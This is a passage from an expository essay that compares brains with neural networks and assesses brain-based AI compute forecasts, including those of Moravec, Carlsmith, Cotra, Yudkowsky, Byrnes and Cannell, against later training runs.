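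If linear prediction suggests that a network resembles your brain more than your neighbour's brain does, the test is probably too easy. A regression can pick out the useful signals from thousands of units and ignore everything else the network does.

Höfling and colleagues therefore added a harder test. They measured how well one person's activity in a single visual area, such as V1, the first visual area of the cortex, matched another person's activity in every visual area. This gives each area a profile. V1 should match V1 best and the higher areas less well, because those areas respond to more complex features. The profiles were very similar from person to person. They then computed the same profile for each network layer. None of the models matched the brain's profiles as closely as people matched one another, and the models with the best ordinary scores often did badly on this test.

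The similarity expected by chance can also grow with model size. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) found that raw similarity between models and fMRI recordings changed with model size, but chance similarity changed almost identically. The paper attributes the larger models' apparent gains to activity that varies smoothly over time in both models and brains.

Höfling and colleagues suggest that brains and networks share general features that suit the regularities of natural scenes, but solve the harder parts of the task differently. A competing principle is that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions, so systems should become more alike as they become more capable. This prediction appears to have held for early image networks but now seems to be failing for the strongest ones, perhaps because recognising photographs still leaves many good solutions.

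### A good match doesn't reveal a size

Even a perfect match in activity would not determine k. Suppose we replace every unit in a network with two identical copies and halve every weight between units. Each unit then gets two inputs of half the strength in place of each original one, so its activity does not change. The new network behaves identically and predicts brain recordings equally well, but it has about four times as many weights because the numbers of sending and receiving units have both doubled.

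Conversely, a brain might use many unreliable synapses where a network uses one precise weight, and an average over thousands of neurons would look the same in both cases. Similarity scores can show whether a network and a brain area do roughly the same job, which any comparison of size requires, but they give no reason to raise or lower the running estimate of k, about a fortieth.

### Why comparing species is different

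People often cite animals as evidence that larger networks will be more capable. Humans have larger brains than other apes and can do much more. If size explains that difference, the argument goes, making networks larger should also make them more capable.

Comparing related species avoids many of the problems described so far. Apes have the same kinds of neurons and synapses, and probably very similar learning rules, so differences in brain size trace out something like the brain's own scaling law. Its constant, a_brain, is about the same for both species, so it cancels out when we compare them, and the comparison depends only on the exponent, α_brain. A network has its own constant and exponent, a_network and α_network. To make as few errors as a brain with S synapses, it needs N parameters, where

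N = (a_network / a_brain)^(1/α_network) × S^(α_brain / α_network)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one species has three times as many synapses as its relative and makes 10% fewer mistakes on some task. That puts α_brain at about 0.096. The number of times larger a network must be to get the same improvement depends on its own exponent:

| Network's exponent | Growth needed for 10% fewer mistakes |
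|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 times |
| 0.1 | 2.9 times |
| 0.05 | 8.2 times |

Scaling exponents vary between learning rules. In the language models that Filipovich and colleagues trained, the compute exponent was almost twice as large with backpropagation as with direct feedback alignment. A scaling curve applies only to the learning rule, design and data used to measure it, so we can't infer the steepness of a network's curve from the ape brain's.

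Species comparisons also can't show how a brain's error compares with that of a network of the same size. Even a 10% difference in error can change k by a factor of more than two without changing anything we observe in the two species.

Even the brain's curve is hard to measure this way. Humans have more synapses than other apes, but they also get more experience, because they have a longer childhood and learn from language. Some of the difference in ability may come from that experience. Synapses can also differ between species. Molnár and colleagues found about four times as many release sites in the human contacts they studied as in the rat ones, though the difference between humans and other apes is probably smaller. And no agreed measure of error covers everything an ape does.

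Comparisons across species can show that, for at least one learning system, increasing connections and experience together kept improving performance up to the size of a human brain. To turn this into a network size, researchers would need the network's exponent, which they can measure by training networks, and a direct comparison in which a brain and a network learn the same task from the same experience. It would be easiest to start with a small animal whose synapses can be counted, but the result would apply to humans only if both exponents held at every size between that animal's brain and ours.

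## What have compute forecasts based on the brain got right and wrong?

The running estimate that a synapse is worth about a fortieth of a parameter concerns a network's size, but people who use the brain to predict when machines will match humans have mostly counted operations. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated, by studying the retina, that a brain does the equivalent of 10 trillion operations a second. He expected strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. According to Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a supercomputer reached it in 2008. Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, but strong AI did not arrive around 2010.

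A fast enough computer still needs the right program, and a neural network gets its program through training. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, estimated the computing power needed to run something as capable as a brain. His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train it that same year.

### Operations per second

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, describes four methods. He relies most on one that counts the signals between cells:

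1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. An average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second.
3. A simple model needs about one FLOP to calculate what an arriving spike does to the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated.
4. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

He also checks how much compute it takes to calculate when each neuron fires. Models that do this need between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, so the total for 10^11 neurons is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

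One argument for a higher estimate comes from the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues used to imitate one cortical neuron, which would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. But later models of the same cell are much smaller. The smallest does about 5 million multiplications a second, or 8 × 10^16 a second for the 16 billion neurons of the cortex, even if every one is as complicated as that cell. The argument for 10^21 is therefore much weaker now, though the top of Carlsmith's range still looks possible.

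Learning could also require more compute than Carlsmith assumes. He expects it to fit within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. David Dalrymple, one of the experts he consulted, has since argued for about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, because he thinks roughly ten quantities near each synapse change in important ways 100 times a second. With 10^14 synapses, that is 10^17 FLOP/s.

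Other reasons favor a lower estimate. Neurons are noisy and often repeat one another's signals, so a model may not need to include each one. Evolution also had to build brains from slow parts, within limits on volume and energy, and could not redesign them from scratch. Carlsmith finds these reasons more convincing than those for a higher estimate.

His other methods are less informative. One takes the compute needed to imitate a part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. Scaling up Moravec's estimate of 10^9 calculations a second for the retina gives between 10^12 and 10^15 for the brain, while scaling up neural networks that predict the retina's output gives between 10^16 and 10^20. Estimates based on the same tissue can therefore differ by a factor of up to 100 million.

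Another method uses the brain's energy use to set an upper limit on its compute. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain that uses 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, and if every FLOP erases at least one bit, it can't do more FLOP a second than that. The real figure is probably far lower, since neurons spend most of their energy on moving ions.

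Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is necessary. These are personal judgements, and Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

The estimate also assumes that someone already has the right program, and Carlsmith doesn't discuss how hard it would be to find or train one. It leaves out memory and the speed at which data can reach the processor. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

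### A lifetime of compute

Cotra turned Carlsmith's rate into an amount of training. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so

lifetime compute = 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

She estimated that this much compute would have cost about $10 million in 2019. That made her doubt the figure, because several companies could have afforded it and none had built anything like a human mind. Networks also seemed to need far more examples than people do.

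She therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by a factor for the inefficiency of human engineering, centred on 1,000, which raised it to about 10^27 FLOP. Part of her case for the factor was that manufactured things tend to use more energy than their natural counterparts, roughly 10 to 1,000 times more to run and 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make. Even after this correction, she gave the lifetime estimate only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

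Most of her forecast relied on other comparisons with biology, which is why people call it "bio anchors". One was the total computation done by all animal brains over evolution, which she estimated at more than 10^40 FLOP. For several others, she assumed a network with about as many parameters as a brain would need and calculated how much computation it would take to train with gradient descent.

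That last approach depends heavily on the conversion factor k. Under the Chinchilla rule, which came out two years later, a network with 10^14 parameters needs 2 × 10^15 tokens, and

training compute = 6 × 10^14 × 2 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP

If k is 1/40, the network has 2.5 trillion parameters and needs 50 trillion tokens, so the compute falls to about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cutting the parameters by a factor of 40 cuts the compute by a factor of 1,600, because a smaller network also needs less data. An error in k is therefore squared in this kind of forecast.

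The rest of the method treats compute as the main bottleneck, as Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains. Cotra projected how fast chips would get cheaper, how much companies would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. The forecast is the date when companies can afford the compute needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

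### What she got wrong

Cotra's assumptions about spending and chip prices were close to what happened. Her largest error was about how fast algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces it to a single study of image networks by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress on a broad task would be slower, and assumed that the compute needed would halve every two to three years. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

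Progress turned out to be much faster than Cotra expected. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that algorithms became about three times as efficient every year, so the compute needed for the same performance halved every seven or eight months. Matching AlexNet had probably become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while many remained for the most advanced models. Compute itself grew 3.6-fold a year. Combined with the gains in efficiency, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold Cotra had expected. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 700.

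The analyst John Crox later put Epoch's growth rates into an updated version of Cotra's model and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was good and one input was bad. That may be too generous. Nobody yet knows when AI will match people at everything, so the retrospective compares Cotra's date with what forecasters expect now, and they could also be wrong.

### Networks that have used more than a lifetime

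The lifetime figure has had a more direct test, since companies have now trained networks with much more compute than that. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. The number of lifetimes this represents depends on how many operations a brain does per second:

| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in a lifetime | GPT-4, in lifetimes | Grok 4, in lifetimes |
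|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (bottom of the range) | 10^22 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's best guess) | 10^24 | 20 | 500 |
| 10^17 (top of the range) | 10^26 | 0.2 | 5 |

If training compute has kept growing 3.6-fold a year since Grok 4, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use around 2 or 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or a few thousand human lifetimes of brain compute at Carlsmith's best guess.

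A neural network trained by gradient descent with a human lifetime's worth of compute doesn't match a person. Chinchilla (2022) used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and was far less capable than an educated adult at most tasks that take more than a few minutes. Cotra was therefore right not to rely on the lifetime figure alone.

Her corrected figure of 10^27 FLOP also seems too low for current methods. It refers to compute used with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a hundred times her corrected figure. Yet Grok 4 still couldn't do everything a person can. Perhaps the efficiency gains apply mainly to the tasks researchers measure, such as predicting text, and less to other things people do.

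The newest systems are much stronger. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest that METR's tasks can reliably measure. Cotra made separate estimates for tasks lasting seconds, weeks and years, and the estimate for tasks lasting seconds is now clearly out of date.

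People improve at a job over months, and the *Continual Learning Exam* showed that networks are still poor at this. Thousands of lifetimes of compute have produced systems that know more than any person and can work for hours without help, but they learn on the job much less well than people do.

### Yudkowsky: brains and machines spend compute differently

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing about advanced AI as a teenager in the 1990s and later became known for warning of its dangers, thinks that no estimate based on biology can tell us when AI will arrive. His essay is an imaginary dialogue between himself and forecasters from Moravec to Open Philanthropy. His main argument is about energy:

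1. The human brain runs on about 20 watts.
2. Nobody would conclude that AI will match people when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers use energy so differently.
3. Machines will also use computation very differently from brains.
4. So the number of operations a brain does isn't evidence of how many a machine needs.

The energy comparison seems absurd because we know how both systems use energy. Yudkowsky thinks the computation comparison seems better only because we know much less about how they use computation.

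He adds that the compute needed depends on how much people know. Forecasters can graph the growth of computing power, but not the growth of knowledge or the compute that each level of knowledge would require. Biology gives only the compute that evolution needed, which is a single point on a different curve. Because knowledge is rarely lost, he expects the true requirement to keep falling and estimates based on the best current method to be too high.

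Yudkowsky is also confident that a good enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than a brain uses. Neurons usually fire well under 200 times a second, so anything a person does in an instant can take at most about 100 steps in a row. A chip can do billions in that time, and many calculations take far fewer operations when each step can use the last one's result. It is also easier for a precise machine to imitate a noisy one than for a noisy machine to imitate a precise one.

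The point about precision is correct, but its effect is probably modest. By the formula fitted to low-precision language models, even a one-bit synapse is worth about a quarter of a precise weight. His further point, that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy allowed by physics, mostly concerns how neurons pump ions. It shows at most that evolution hasn't perfected everything, because a brain can waste energy on each operation without doing unnecessary operations.

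Yudkowsky's energy argument holds against the lifetime estimate, because a brain and a neural network differ in method as well as scale. The argument is weaker for networks of similar design. Among these, compute predicts performance quite well, and scaling laws measure that relationship. Energy use is not a good predictor, because a newer chip does the same calculation with less energy.

Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He was right that Cotra had underestimated progress in algorithms. He pointed out that if the compute requirement halved only every two or three years, researchers could have matched GPT-2 with pre-2017 techniques and about twice the compute, which he found implausible. He also expected AI well before the 2050s, and most forecasters have moved in that direction.

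Yudkowsky expected a new approach to make compute forecasts based on the brain irrelevant, but Astral Codex Ten argues that this hadn't happened by 2026. Progress has come mainly from larger training runs, and researchers could measure improvements in algorithms as a multiple of compute. Yudkowsky gave mixture of experts as an example of a technique that might change things, though he didn't expect it to go anywhere. It is now standard in large models such as DeepSeek-V3, but it has reduced the compute needed for training by gradient descent without replacing gradient descent.

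He was also only partly right about the direction of the error. Cotra's date was probably too late, but the lifetime figure was too low for networks trained by gradient descent.

### Byrnes: a different algorithm with different scaling laws

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks the lifetime estimate deserves much more weight than Cotra gave it. He assumes that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm, that this algorithm is radically different from a deep neural network, that people could understand it, and that someone will eventually work it out. He says he is arguing only for what follows from these assumptions.

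If they hold, Cotra's reasons for dismissing the estimate no longer apply:

- Different learning algorithms can have different scaling laws. In a well-known 2020 study, an older type of recurrent network and a Transformer followed separate curves as they grew. The large data needs of current networks therefore don't show that a brain-like algorithm would need as much.
- It doesn't matter that companies could already afford 10^24 FLOP, because nobody can run an algorithm that nobody has discovered.
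- A penalty for human inefficiency counts the same thing twice. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already the cost of doing a brain's work on a computer.

Byrnes illustrates the last point with power consumption. A computer that does 5 billion FLOP per joule would need 200 kilowatts to run at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10,000 times what a brain uses. That figure already includes the computer's inefficiency, so a forecaster who multiplied it by 1,000, on the assumption that human machines are generally that much less efficient than natural ones, would count the inefficiency twice and get 200 megawatts.

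He goes further and argues that the right correction is well below 1, because simulating a system part by part usually takes much more work than doing the same job directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Some circuits of about 30 neurons do little more than produce a regular wave, which a programmer could produce with one line of code. Rougher simulations of a 1990 games console ran its games on ordinary PCs in the 1990s, but in 2011 a programmer struggled to make an exact simulation run at full speed on a PC about 1,000 times faster than the console.

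Carlsmith's estimate is for a model of the brain's signals, so it may be closer to an estimate for a faithful copy of the brain. On this basis, Byrnes considers 10^14 FLOP/s, about the speed of one high-end gaming graphics card, a very conservative upper limit for running a human-level system. In 2025 he guessed that training such a system could take one-thousandth of the compute that companies used to train language models in 2022.

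If we take Chinchilla as the 2022 model, that would be about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 12 weeks on one such card. Spread over a billion seconds, it is 6 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about one-seventeenth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range. So Byrnes's guess requires people to write the brain's algorithm in a form that needs far less computation than a model of spikes and synapses. The games console shows that such a saving is possible, but engineers already understood everything the console did.

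Memory speed is another difficulty. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI, objected that a graphics card can do 10^14 operations a second only if the numbers reach the processor in time. If each of 10^14 spikes a second requires reading one byte, the card must read 10^14 bytes a second, but it can manage only about 10^12. The job would therefore need about 100 cards, even if one card could do the arithmetic.

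Byrnes replied that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of useful information, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse, and that a GPU can read that much 100 times a second. He reasoned that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and still hold 100 times as many facts as a person, so a person's facts would fit in one gigabyte. If those facts take up a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds 10 gigabytes. He later allowed that the total could be ten times higher.

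Like Hinton's argument, this one measures connections by the facts they store, but most synapses probably do something else. The estimate from earlier sections implies about 2.5 trillion parameters. At four bits each, these take 1.25 terabytes, more than 100 times Byrnes's original figure. If the earlier estimate is closer to the truth, Cannell is right that one card isn't enough.

The compute used by language models isn't evidence against Byrnes's argument, which is about a different algorithm, but the argument does have weak points. The best evidence so far suggests that cortical neurons receive individual error signals, as backpropagation would require, so the brain's algorithm may differ less from a deep network's than he assumes. He also expects that language models will never reach human-level ability, however much compute companies use. That becomes a little less likely as these models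 become able to complete longer tasks. But a system that can work alone for a day or two is still far from meeting his own standard, which is to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

### Cannell: one curve for brains and networks

Cannell defends the comparison that Yudkowsky rejects. In 2022 he proposed that the ability of a brain or network depends mostly on

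P = C × T

where C is the number of operations in each step and T is the number of steps over a lifetime or training run. This assumes an efficient learning method and a capacity that matches the amount of data. He included the computers that mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum to show why the conditions matter. Together they had done about 5 × 10^28 operations, but they stored and learned nothing.

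He expects brains and networks to follow the same curve because both are under pressure not to waste compute. Brains have to economise on energy and companies on money. The human brain also looks like an ordinary primate brain made larger, and humans have a long childhood and learn through language from everyone who came before them. On this view it needs no special algorithm. Cannell chose 17 brains, brain regions and networks, estimated P for each, and compared that order with his own ranking of their abilities. Some of his figures are:

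| System | Total operations (P) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Atari game player, DQN | 4 × 10^15 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| Monkey's visual cortex | 10^21 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| Minecraft player, VPT | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human brain | 10^25 |

Cannell concluded that AI should have matched honey bees between 2012 and 2016 and ravens between 2016 and 2024, and that it should match people between 2026 and 2032. He gave about a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032, and expected it decades before Cotra did. He was right that networks would become more general as their training compute grew.

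But the fit is weak evidence that one operation in a brain is equivalent to one operation in a network. The systems in the table span 14 powers of ten, and no common test covers a honey bee, an Atari player and a raven, so Cannell had to rank them by judgement. If we divided every network's figure by 100, GPT-3 would rank between a cat and a raven. Many people would find that just as reasonable, so the ranking can't rule out a conversion factor of 100.

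The six whole animal brains also can't show that compute, rather than storage capacity, is what matters, because they rank in the same order on both in Cannell's own figures. The networks are somewhat better evidence, because AlphaGo had far less capacity than GPT-3 but used a lot of compute to learn one game very well.

His estimates for brains also vary widely. The 2022 figure for the language areas of the human cortex was 10^24 operations, but in a later exchange with Byrnes he suggested 10^21 to 10^22, which is below GPT-3's 3 × 10^23. He explained the difference by comparing the cortex to a much larger network trained on much less data. If that is right, two learners can reach similar ability with different amounts of compute, depending on how much experience they have, and P alone doesn't determine ability.

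Later training runs are also a problem for the formula. Grok 4's training used about 50 times as many operations as Cannell estimates for a human lifetime, so the formula, taken literally, implies that it should be more capable than any person. Cannell allows for this by saying that new algorithms may still be necessary and that large language models correspond to the language areas, not the whole brain. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that compute alone doesn't determine when a network will match a person.

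### What large training runs can't show

The record supports both Cotra's decision to add a large correction for networks trained by gradient descent and Yudkowsky's doubt that a brain's operations can tell us how much compute a machine needs. It fits Cannell's view only if the conversion between brains and networks is loose. It provides almost no evidence for or against Byrnes's view.

If a network trained with 10^28 FLOP matched people at everything, we would know that 10^28 FLOP is enough for this method, though a better method might need a millionth as much. If the network fell short, we would know that this method needs more compute, more varied data or a better design. We couldn't infer from either result how much compute a brain-like algorithm needs, because nobody has written and trained one.

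Estimating compute needs from a single learning rule can be misleading. In experiments by Filipovich and colleagues, direct feedback alignment needed far more extra compute than backpropagation to improve a language model by the same amount. If researchers had only used direct feedback alignment, they would have greatly overestimated how much compute language modeling takes, and running larger models with it wouldn't have revealed the mistake. A better rule than backpropagation could also exist, and running larger models with backpropagation wouldn't reveal it.

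The large networks also train on far more text than any person could read, and learn many things no person knows. Some of the 500 lifetimes of compute used to train Grok 4 therefore went into that extra knowledge, and some was needed because the network learns less efficiently. To separate the two, researchers would have to train a network on roughly what one person sees, hears and does, and nobody has done this at the scale of a whole childhood.
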